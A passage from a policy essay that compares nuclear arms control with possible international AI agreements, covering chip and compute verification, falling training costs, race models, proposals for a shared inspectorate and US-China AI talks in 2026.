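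Some proposals would begin with all five permanent members of the UN Security Council and let India, Pakistan and Israel join later. Albertson suggests that the United States, Britain and France jointly offer to exchange information on their arsenals with Russia and China, with limited visits. This would meet Russia's demand to include Britain and France, and if China refused, it would have to explain why it alone had done so. But China has not yielded to shaming so far, and the proposal depends on the kind of openness China has resisted most. Fella and colleagues add that vague promises can increase suspicion, because governments will disagree about whether anyone has broken them.

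### Which designs only buy time

Agreements to give warning of launches do the most to reduce the effect of adding a third party. China could join one without changing what the United States and Russia need from each other, and Britain, France or India could join later on the same terms. However, these agreements don't limit any weapons.

A halt in producing bomb material avoids the argument over ratios, but countries outside the agreement would still matter. China also has to consider India, which could go on producing. The launcher limit would make it easier to hold the United States, Russia and China to the same number despite their unequal arsenals, because their launcher totals are already fairly close. It would work only if the United States did not insist on matching Russia and China combined.

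Equal ceilings on warheads mostly postpone the problem until China approaches the limit, and a freeze postpones it until China insists on equality. Albertson's treaty would postpone it for ten years at most, and he presents the treaty as a bridge to harder decisions about China. Delay can be worthwhile, as when SALT I's freeze led to an agreement on equal ceilings. But if China catches up with the United States and Russia in the meantime, equal ceilings will leave each country facing a combined force twice the size of its own.

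## Verifying limits on many AI developers

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), an early attempt to work out how governments could check an AI agreement, compares three types of nuclear agreement: non-proliferation treaties, limits on American and Russian weapons, and test bans, which about 300 sensor stations help to monitor. Baker found no known major failure by the strongest monitoring system of each type, though governments have rarely tested these systems by attempting a serious violation. Under earlier systems, inspectors missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The designers of those inspections had apparently assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plants. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if inspectors visited only the data centres that developers chose to declare.

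Baker proposed monitoring chips because the other ingredients of AI progress, algorithms and data, are harder to track. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips. A treaty could require each chip to keep a log of its activity that would show any tampering. Baker thought the difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had already overcome, if engineers developed affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and if governments set up a limited system early and could expand it quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, inspected only research reactors at first.

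The study gives more reason for optimism about verification methods than about verifying many parties. Nuclear inspections across many countries mostly checked states without nuclear weapons, but an AI agreement would have to cover many developers that already have what the agreement limits and intend to keep it.

### What inspectors could observe

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into three tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer's declared work follows the rules, that its known data centres do no undeclared work, and that it has no hidden data centres. A cheater would choose whichever kind of violation was hardest to detect.

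New chips are the easiest thing to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could register every new chip and track it to a data centre, much as American inspectors at Votkinsk checked the missiles leaving the gate.

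Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. New START, by comparison, allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers. A chip is also much easier to smuggle than a missile and, unlike plutonium, gives off no radiation.

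Large data centres are visible from space, as missile silos were. Ten thousand H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. A program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Satellite images also don't show what a data centre is computing, just as they didn't show how many warheads were on the missile in a silo.

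Inspectors would need records to verify that developers are keeping to the limits. Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe a method called compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A developer keeps a register of everything its chips do, and inspectors rerun a sample of that work on computers that both sides trust. The developer then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The register resembles the lists that Washington and Moscow exchanged under New START, but inspectors could check those lists against the missiles themselves, whereas a finished training run leaves only records and a model.

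Site visits could begin immediately. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras to make sure that none were removed. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often make up for technology that is not ready. Testing the models is harder, because inspectors would need to know that the model they were given was the one the developer used. They would also need reliable tests, since a model's capabilities can't be counted the way New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, and the science of testing models is still young.

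Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks:

1. security features inside the chips;
2. devices that read the data passing between chips;
3. power meters and other sensors, combined with reruns of declared work;
4. programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence agencies.

If each layer had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, all six together would catch it 88 per cent of the time. But the first three still need substantial research, and Baker and colleagues expect that violators could evade them until that research is done. The last three alone would catch a violation 66 per cent of the time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly concludes that international proposals depend on chip-based checks that do not yet exist in a form governments could rely on.

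### What inspectors could give away

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why inspections work better for some technologies than for others. They compared 24 technologies by how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian uses and how widely each was used in the armed forces and the economy. Long-range missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, so inspectors can check them without seeing much else. When the military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used, inspections have to be more intrusive and expose more secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" because states have reached hardly any agreements on such technologies.

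AI seems to belong in the dead zone, since the same chips can train a medical model or a tool for hacking. A limit on training compute avoids part of this problem because inspectors only have to measure the size of a training run, not judge its purpose. But civilian developers would have to obey the limit too. Inspectors would also still work near commercial and military secrets, so the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described for weapons would remain.

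Some AI secrets are unusually easy to steal. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, has the model, whereas an inspector can't acquire a missile by visiting a missile base. Training methods are even easier to pass on, because a few sentences may be enough to explain one. If a developer also works for an army or an intelligence service, its records could reveal what those customers are doing.

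METR, a research organisation that assesses AI risks, studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". It was therefore willing to show the evidence to METR but not to its rivals, who would have to trust METR's findings without seeing that evidence. A leak could help ten competitors among the eleven frontier developers listed earlier, compared with one in a two-party agreement.

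Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This would be valuable practice for a future inspectorate, but Anthropic is choosing the evaluators itself, and a rival government would be unlikely to accept inspectors chosen that way.

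The nuclear record on protecting what inspectors learn is mixed. Baker's 2023 study quotes an IAEA history reporting no substantiated leak of inspection data since 1970. But the CIA reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq for its own purposes. The IAEA mostly handles civilian plants' records, which are probably worth less to a thief than the weights of a leading AI model.

Technology could reduce the exposure. Secure areas inside a chip could run an agreed test on a model without showing inspectors its weights or showing the developer any secret test questions. Scher and Thiergart also suggest restricting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. It could still answer users' questions but not efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors would not have to read any code. However,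 every party would have to trust these devices, including a Chinese developer whose chips come from an American company.

Checks on research would expose more of a developer's secrets than other checks would. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how to enforce a ban on certain research, which might be necessary if better methods kept making dangerous models cheaper. A cheater could develop a forbidden method on a small secret cluster but might need a large, monitored one to make full use of it. Inspectors at the large cluster would search all its training code for new methods, so they would read the information Anthropic wanted to keep from its competitors.

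### A compute limit and falling costs

Suppose governments forbid training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations because they think a model trained with that much compute would be dangerous. An H100 chip can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. If training achieves 40 per cent of that speed and lasts 100 days, each chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. A run at the limit therefore takes about 29,000 chips.

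Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. According to Epoch AI, a research group that uses the paper's framework, the method compares the growth in models' capabilities with the compute used to train them, to separate the effect of better software from that of more compute. If that rate holds, a capability that initially takes 10²⁶ operations of training compute will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ after t years.

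| Time since the agreement | Operations needed for the same capability | H100 chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 1 year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 | 4.8 MW |
| 2 years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| 3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 130 | 0.13 MW |

After about seven months, the data centre needed would shrink below 10 megawatts, the smallest size that satellites can reliably spot. A patient cheater could stay below that size from the first day by training on 9,600 chips for 300 days. After two years, 800 chips would be enough, not much more than a small university cluster has.

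If governments left the limit at 10²⁶ operations, after two years a developer could legally train a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations at the start. If they instead lowered the limit each year, to 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years, it would still stop the same models, but many more developers could break it and inspectors would have to watch them all.

Developers would also have to keep more complete records. A data centre with 50,000 H100s has 5 million chip-days in a 100-day period. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs 2.9 million chip-days, so the owner can rule one out by accounting for 42 per cent of the total. To rule out a run of 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, the owner would have to account for more than 98 per cent.

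The starting point of 10²⁶ is realistic. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less compute than this, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a strict limit: one of 10²⁴, one of 10²⁵ and two of 10²⁷. The two highest limits would have allowed most of that year's Claude models, which used less than a tenth of the permitted compute.

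LessWrong user backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because chips outside the monitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models had probably taken more than 10²⁶ operations. The reply is fair, but at a sixfold improvement each year, needing three times as much compute would delay the problem by only about seven months.

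Progress could be slower or faster than the constant rate assumed here. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. If efficiency improved only threefold a year for smaller runs, the two-year requirement would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 3,200 chips. Progress could also speed up as AI does more of the research.

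Some developers are looking for something better to limit than compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would not have to change whenever training became more efficient.

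But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Three Claude models with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, Radar Digital reports. A limit on loss could therefore push developers towards more reinforcement learning, much as the limits on launchers in the 1970s left the superpowers free to add warheads. A loss limit would also be harder to check from outside. Inspectors would need a common test, because companies currently measure loss on different sets of text, and they would need access to each model before reinforcement learning.

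### Many developers, few factories

Open-weight models extend the problem to people who could never have trained such a model themselves. Anyone who downloads one may need only a little more training to give it a dangerous skill. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training. At the speeds assumed above, 29 chips would reach that limit in 100 days, and no satellite could find them. Baker and colleagues confine most of their methods to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and they accept that smaller activities may also be dangerous.

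Inspectors would have a much better chance of verifying limits before a model's weights are published. Few developers can train a leading model from scratch, and an agreement could require them to test it before publishing the weights. After publication, inspectors would have to account for anyone with a few dozen chips.

Renting computing power makes limits harder to verify in some ways and easier in others. A company can train a large model without owning any chips, so a register of owners won't show who is using them. A customer could also divide a run among several providers. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each might train a model together, and six such sites would have enough chips for the 10²⁶ run. But renting keeps chips in data centres that belong to relatively few companies. Two of the eight proposals would make those companies verify their customers'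 identities, as banks do.

The small number of chip factories helps verification most, because the same suppliers serve nearly every developer. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each built their own missiles, and neither could cut off the other's supply. An AI agreement could track new chips at the factories however many developers it covered, and governments could stop production as a last resort.

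This advantage has political limits. Most of the critical companies are in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States, so Beijing could see control of the factories as American control of China's AI industry. China also makes some of its own AI chips, and American export restrictions encourage it to make more. Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement.

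Controls on factories also don't affect chips already sold. About a million of those chips may be unaccounted for. If all of them were as fast as H100s and cheats held them all, they could support about 35 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. Two years later, the same chips could support more than 1,200 runs that produced equally capable models.

More developers also make it more likely that at least one will try to cheat. If each had a 2 per cent chance of trying in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attempt would be 4 per cent with two developers, 20 per cent with eleven and 87 per cent with a hundred. How much this matters depends on the agreement's purpose. If it is meant to stop a race between the leading companies, a small developer's secret model may do little harm, just as a few hidden missiles would have done little to change the balance between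 the superpowers. If a single model could cause a catastrophe, inspectors would have to catch nearly every attempt. The concentrated supply of chips probably makes it possible to stop a race for some years, but catching nearly every attempt looks much harder once 800 chips are enough for one.

### A shared inspectorate

If developers inspected one another, each would have to let in its competitors. Researchers connected with the Alva Myrdal Centre, which produced the comparison of 31 agreements, recommend a new international body instead. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analysed 99 checking mechanisms from 33 treaties. The parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of bilateral cases. Inspectors came from an institution in 47 per cent of multilateral cases and 5 per cent of bilateral ones.

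These figures show what governments have chosen, not what worked best. Even among multilateral treaties, a little over half the mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors. The practical argument for a shared body is stronger. Such a body could keep one developer's secrets from the others, and governments would find it harder to dismiss its conclusions as a rival's propaganda.

The proposed body would work in three layers. A monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing use, along with any data that developers volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and other sites when the data looked odd or a member state asked. Sufficiently suspicious computing activity would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government would have to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues included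 the automatic trigger because states rarely demand such inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally.

Automatic triggers would produce false alarms, and a lower compute limit would produce more of them. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If 1 per cent of sites looked suspicious by chance each month, inspectors would have 3 to 13 unnecessary visits a month at the higher threshold and 100 to 300 at the lower one. A government could still refuse to let them in, though the refusal would be informative.

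The rules would need frequent revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that inspection procedures for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997, whereas AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. Agreement on each revision would take longer with more members. Adopting some revisions by majority vote might avoid some of the delay. Baker found that the IAEA could adopt some new inspection techniques this way, while changes that national parliaments had to approve took years longer.

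Staffing may be the hardest problem. International weapons inspectors earn between $80,000 and $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Developers would most want to hire the people best able to spot a hidden training run, and an inspector who took such a job would bring knowledge of other developers' methods. The inspectorate could bar its staff from joining a developer for several years after leaving, but this would make it even harder to recruit them.

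## Who would have to join an AI agreement, and whether two can start it

Having more developers makes an agreement harder to police, and may also make the race more dangerous if there is no agreement. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examined the second effect with a short mathematical model. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and many later papers on AI races cite it.

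### A race without an agreement

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
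- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Here e stands for enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when μ is large, ability mostly decides the race.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and if it does, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. In equilibrium, when no team can do better by changing its own safety level, the gain equals the cost:

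s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, because a team's recklessness hurts it only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

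| Teams | Chance of disaster if no capability is known | If each team knows only its own | If each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 11 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the biggest risks and are less likely to win against a larger field. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent, but going to eleven raises it to 39 per cent.

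In this model, teams that know nothing about capabilities, and so can't see that a rival is close behind, are always at least as safe as better-informed ones. When every capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 takes only a tenth of the possible precautions.

The model has no agreement to check, so this doesn't necessarily contradict arms control's reliance on transparency. Its teams learn who is ahead, whereas nuclear inspectors are supposed to learn whether a rival is keeping a promise. An inspector at an AI company might learn both. That is a reason to prefer something like the Trilateral Initiative's sealed box, which showed inspectors only a red or green light. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the race, and they warn that secrecy can make agreements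 harder to reach.

In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" suggested that real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Developers now publish test scores when they release a model, so the model's public-information case probably fits better. With eleven teams, secrecy would lower the risk only from 83 to 82 per cent. These percentages deserve little weight, because nobody can measure μ and the real race may have more than one winner.

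### Whether racing pays

Later models make different assumptions about what a disaster does and whom it hurts. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hurts every firm equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on developers who ignore safety, while careful ones spend more and move more slowly. A company that expects to bear the damage itself has a selfish reason to be careful. Real AI accidents probably range from those that hurt only the developer to those that hurt everyone.

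Even an enormous shared danger may not stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players keep racing however large the catastrophe is, because they fear coming second. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, a developer that waits faces much the same catastrophe and also loses the prize.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The paper argues that racing increases several risks, that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think, and that it makes rivals more likely to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead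 countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The crux is how dangerous each government believes racing to be. As an invented example, suppose a country values winning the race at 100, holding back together with its rival at 60, losing at 20 and a disaster at 0. If racing is nearly safe, racing alone is worth nearly 100, so the country will race even if its rival holds back. But suppose the chance of disaster is 60 per cent if one country races and 70 per cent if both do, with each equally likely to win. The country's expected payoffs are then:

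| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 60 | 8 |
| Country races | 40 | 18 |

Now the country does best by doing whatever its rival does. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the rival will too. With two parties, that takes only modest trust. If eleven developers had the same payoffs and one racer was enough to spoil the agreement, each would need to be about 90 per cent confident that each of the other ten would hold back.

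### Washington and Beijing first

That arithmetic is a reason to start with two governments. Of the eleven frontier developers listed at the start, ten are in the United States or China, and each government can make rules for its own companies. Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce their number. In the table above, the risk halves when the number of teams falls from eleven to two and capabilities are public. A treaty would bring a smaller benefit, because companies would still compete within its limits.

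In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty that relies on a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would cap training runs at 10²⁴ operations and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The two countries could press others to join. For example, the United States and its allies could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out. American and Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most of those releases before anyone downloaded them.

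The United States and the Soviet Union used a similar approach for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they largely settled between themselves before asking others to sign. The approach worked with most countries, but not with every state that wanted nuclear weapons.

Outsiders could catch up much faster in AI than in nuclear weapons. The superpowers could overlook British and French missiles because there were so few. If Washington and Beijing stopped at training runs of 10²⁶ operations and training efficiency improved sixfold a year, an outside developer with a tenth of that compute could match the capability they had stopped at in about 15 months. A developer with a hundredth would need about 31 months. It would probably take longer in practice, because much of the improvement in methods comes from the American and Chinese companies that would be slowing down. Even so, the two governments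 would have to use the first few years to bring others in, or include an escape clause like the one in the 1930 naval treaty, which an outsider's progress could trigger.

An outsider to an AI agreement can also take customers from companies that keep it, a risk that French submarines did not pose in nuclear arms control. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model. A week later, Nvidia lost about $589 billion of its market value in one day (Dodge and Hochberg 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*). A free model from a country outside the agreement could put similar pressure on American and Chinese companies that had agreed to go slowly.

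### Plans that begin with everyone

The alternative is to start with many countries. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, along with an action plan for international cooperation and shared technology. A year later, according to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai. The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including scientists and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do.

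A wide agreement would address the worry about outsiders and give a say to countries that have no frontier developer but would suffer in a disaster. But the UN panel and dialogue have no power to limit what any developer trains, and the widest arms treaties before 1972 also required little of the strongest states. A ban on a few uses might get wide support early, because most countries would give up little by signing. A limit on training would restrict the United States and China far more than anyone else, and they are unlikely to let a large assembly decide it for them.

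Dodge and Hochberg see a further danger in broad bodies. They compare China's plan with Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Some of the equipment and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. In their view, China is proposing the new organization to write the rules and get access to foreign technology. Atoms for Peace is a good argument against a body that shares advanced models or chips, but not against one that only inspects or sets limits.

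### The case for making no agreement

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg oppose an AI agreement, however many countries join. Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, which is sceptical of nuclear arms control, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that China would cheat while American courts made American companies comply. China is also behind in the most capable models and in chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

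Dodge and Hochberg add that AI has nothing suitable to count. The same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. They think neither inspections nor ceilings can work for computing time, model weights, engineers or electricity, which are what countries compete over. They want the United States to deny China and its partners chips, software and cloud computing, and to develop AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the West's control of the critical supplies could last another five to ten years.

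The argument about cheating is serious, since the Soviet Union built an illegal radar and the United States says Russia built a banned missile. But a limit doesn't have to help the country that is behind. An equal ceiling on AI would let China catch up, as it would with warheads, but a freeze would not.

Their alternative, denying chips to China, also depends on controls they say governments cannot enforce. They argue that nobody could enforce a treaty because Chinese buyers have got around chip restrictions, for example by renting computing power or using false paperwork for servers shipped through Singapore. The same evasion would weaken denial, and preventing it would mean tracking chips and checking who rents them, which is most of what inspectors would need to verify a compute limit. Denial also does nothing about accidents at American companies, which in Armstrong and colleagues' model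 become more likely as rivals get closer.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other. Trump and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York that September, and American officials proposed a system for reporting AI incidents. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion at that month's trade talks the first dialogue on the subject.

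Xi then made a state visit to Washington, after which each government published its own account. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both accounts include a dialogue about risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called it an AI dialogue and put the next exchange "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's new name for the technology, but the Chinese text did not use it. It also reports that neither side had explained what counts as an incident or what a warning would contain.

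China and the US also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to Huizhong Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

Chinese negotiators seem to have wanted November's meeting to fill some of the gaps. The fullest agenda is in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The two sides would define what counts as a major risk and decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report. The article also calls for more countries to have a voice, so China appears to regard the two-country talks as a route to wider ones.

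Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump, however, had said in September that he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to keep the American lead.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. On 8 October a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman would not give a date and referred reporters to the responsible department, according to the Chinese news service Wallstreetcn (2026). Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary of 24 November, still described the session as scheduled for that month. Neither government appears to have announced that it took place. The White House might count Trump and Xi's conversation in Shenzhen on 19 November as the exchange, since its wording required only an exchange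 by November.

The two presidents reached an understanding about military AI in Shenzhen, on the day of their three-way statement with Putin about nuclear war. The details come mainly from a television interview Bessent gave the next day, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". These promises differ, because a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Caixin's headline on the meeting was that the two countries should keep AI under human control, with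 no mention of the military.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They don't limit either country's AI development, leave the balance between the two countries unchanged, and have no verification or enforcement. She thinks they could still make accidental escalation less likely by helping each side understand what the other is doing. Her description also fits the understanding on military AI, which would restrict how armed forces use the technology but has no way to check compliance.

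Confidence-building measures can come before limits, as the 1963 hotline came nine years before SALT I, but seventeen years of talks among the five recognized nuclear-weapon states have produced no limits. An AI incident channel has a further weakness, because the first people to notice an incident may work for a company with good reason to keep quiet. Each government would therefore need to require its own developers to report incidents. Abiri points out that a warning system helps only after something has gone wrong. Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, and a shared rule on this would be a form of restraint.

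An AI incident channel, at least, would be easy to extend to more countries. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments quickly agreed on a convention that requires countries to warn others about nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. It has well over a hundred parties, and joining did not require them to agree on how many reactors each should have.

### Bargaining over a product

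Limits on AI development would be harder to negotiate because private companies build and sell the technology. If the United States accepted a national limit on training compute, it would have to divide the allowance among at least five companies. Four Soviet successor states shared one warhead ceiling under START I, but three of them were giving up their weapons entirely, and no leading AI company is likely to give up its whole share of training compute.

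The American government can act quickly against a single company. Dodge and Hochberg write that in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and that the company withdrew them from public release. They complain that the letter was too vague for anyone to tell what it covered. So the government probably has enough power to enforce an AI agreement at home, but a lasting limit would need clearer rules and would have to survive lobbying and lawsuits.

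Limiting warships and missiles saves money because they earn nothing, but a limit on AI would cost companies sales and governments tax revenue, which makes an agreement harder to reach. The expense of the AI race may help, because companies that could count on their rivals to slow down might be glad to spend less. OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion building plan in January 2025, though Dodge and Hochberg report that actual spending has lagged well behind. Companies could break competition law by arranging a slowdown among themselves, so they have a reason to want governments involved.

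Efficiency gains would also weaken a compute limit while the two sides were negotiating it. The SALT I talks took two and a half years. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a limit proposed on the first day of such talks would, by the signing, allow a model that would have needed 88 times as much compute at the start. The two sides would have to agree on a way of revising the limit rather than a fixed number.

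AI also has no agreed unit for measuring parity. Soviet and American negotiators argued over which bombers to count, but both accepted that launchers mattered. AI negotiators could measure chips, training compute, the abilities of the best model or the number of people using it. The United States would probably insist on a measure that protected its lead in the most capable models, while China would want one that left it room to catch up. This is another reason to start with rules about conduct, such as testing before release, because the same rules can apply to the leader and the follower.

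The strongest reason to expect an AI agreement is that AI may endanger whoever builds it. A country's own missiles rarely threaten it, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, carelessness by the winner of the AI race harms the winner as much as the losers. Each government would then have a selfish reason to restrain its own companies and to want its rival's companies to be careful. The closest nuclear precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty, because radioactive fallout harmed the testing countries' own people as well as everyone else.

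Fallout could be measured, however, while governments disagree on how dangerous advanced AI is. Bessent said after Shenzhen that keeping the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". A president who believes that probably puts the chance of disaster below 40 per cent, the point in the invented example at which holding back together becomes worth more than racing alone.
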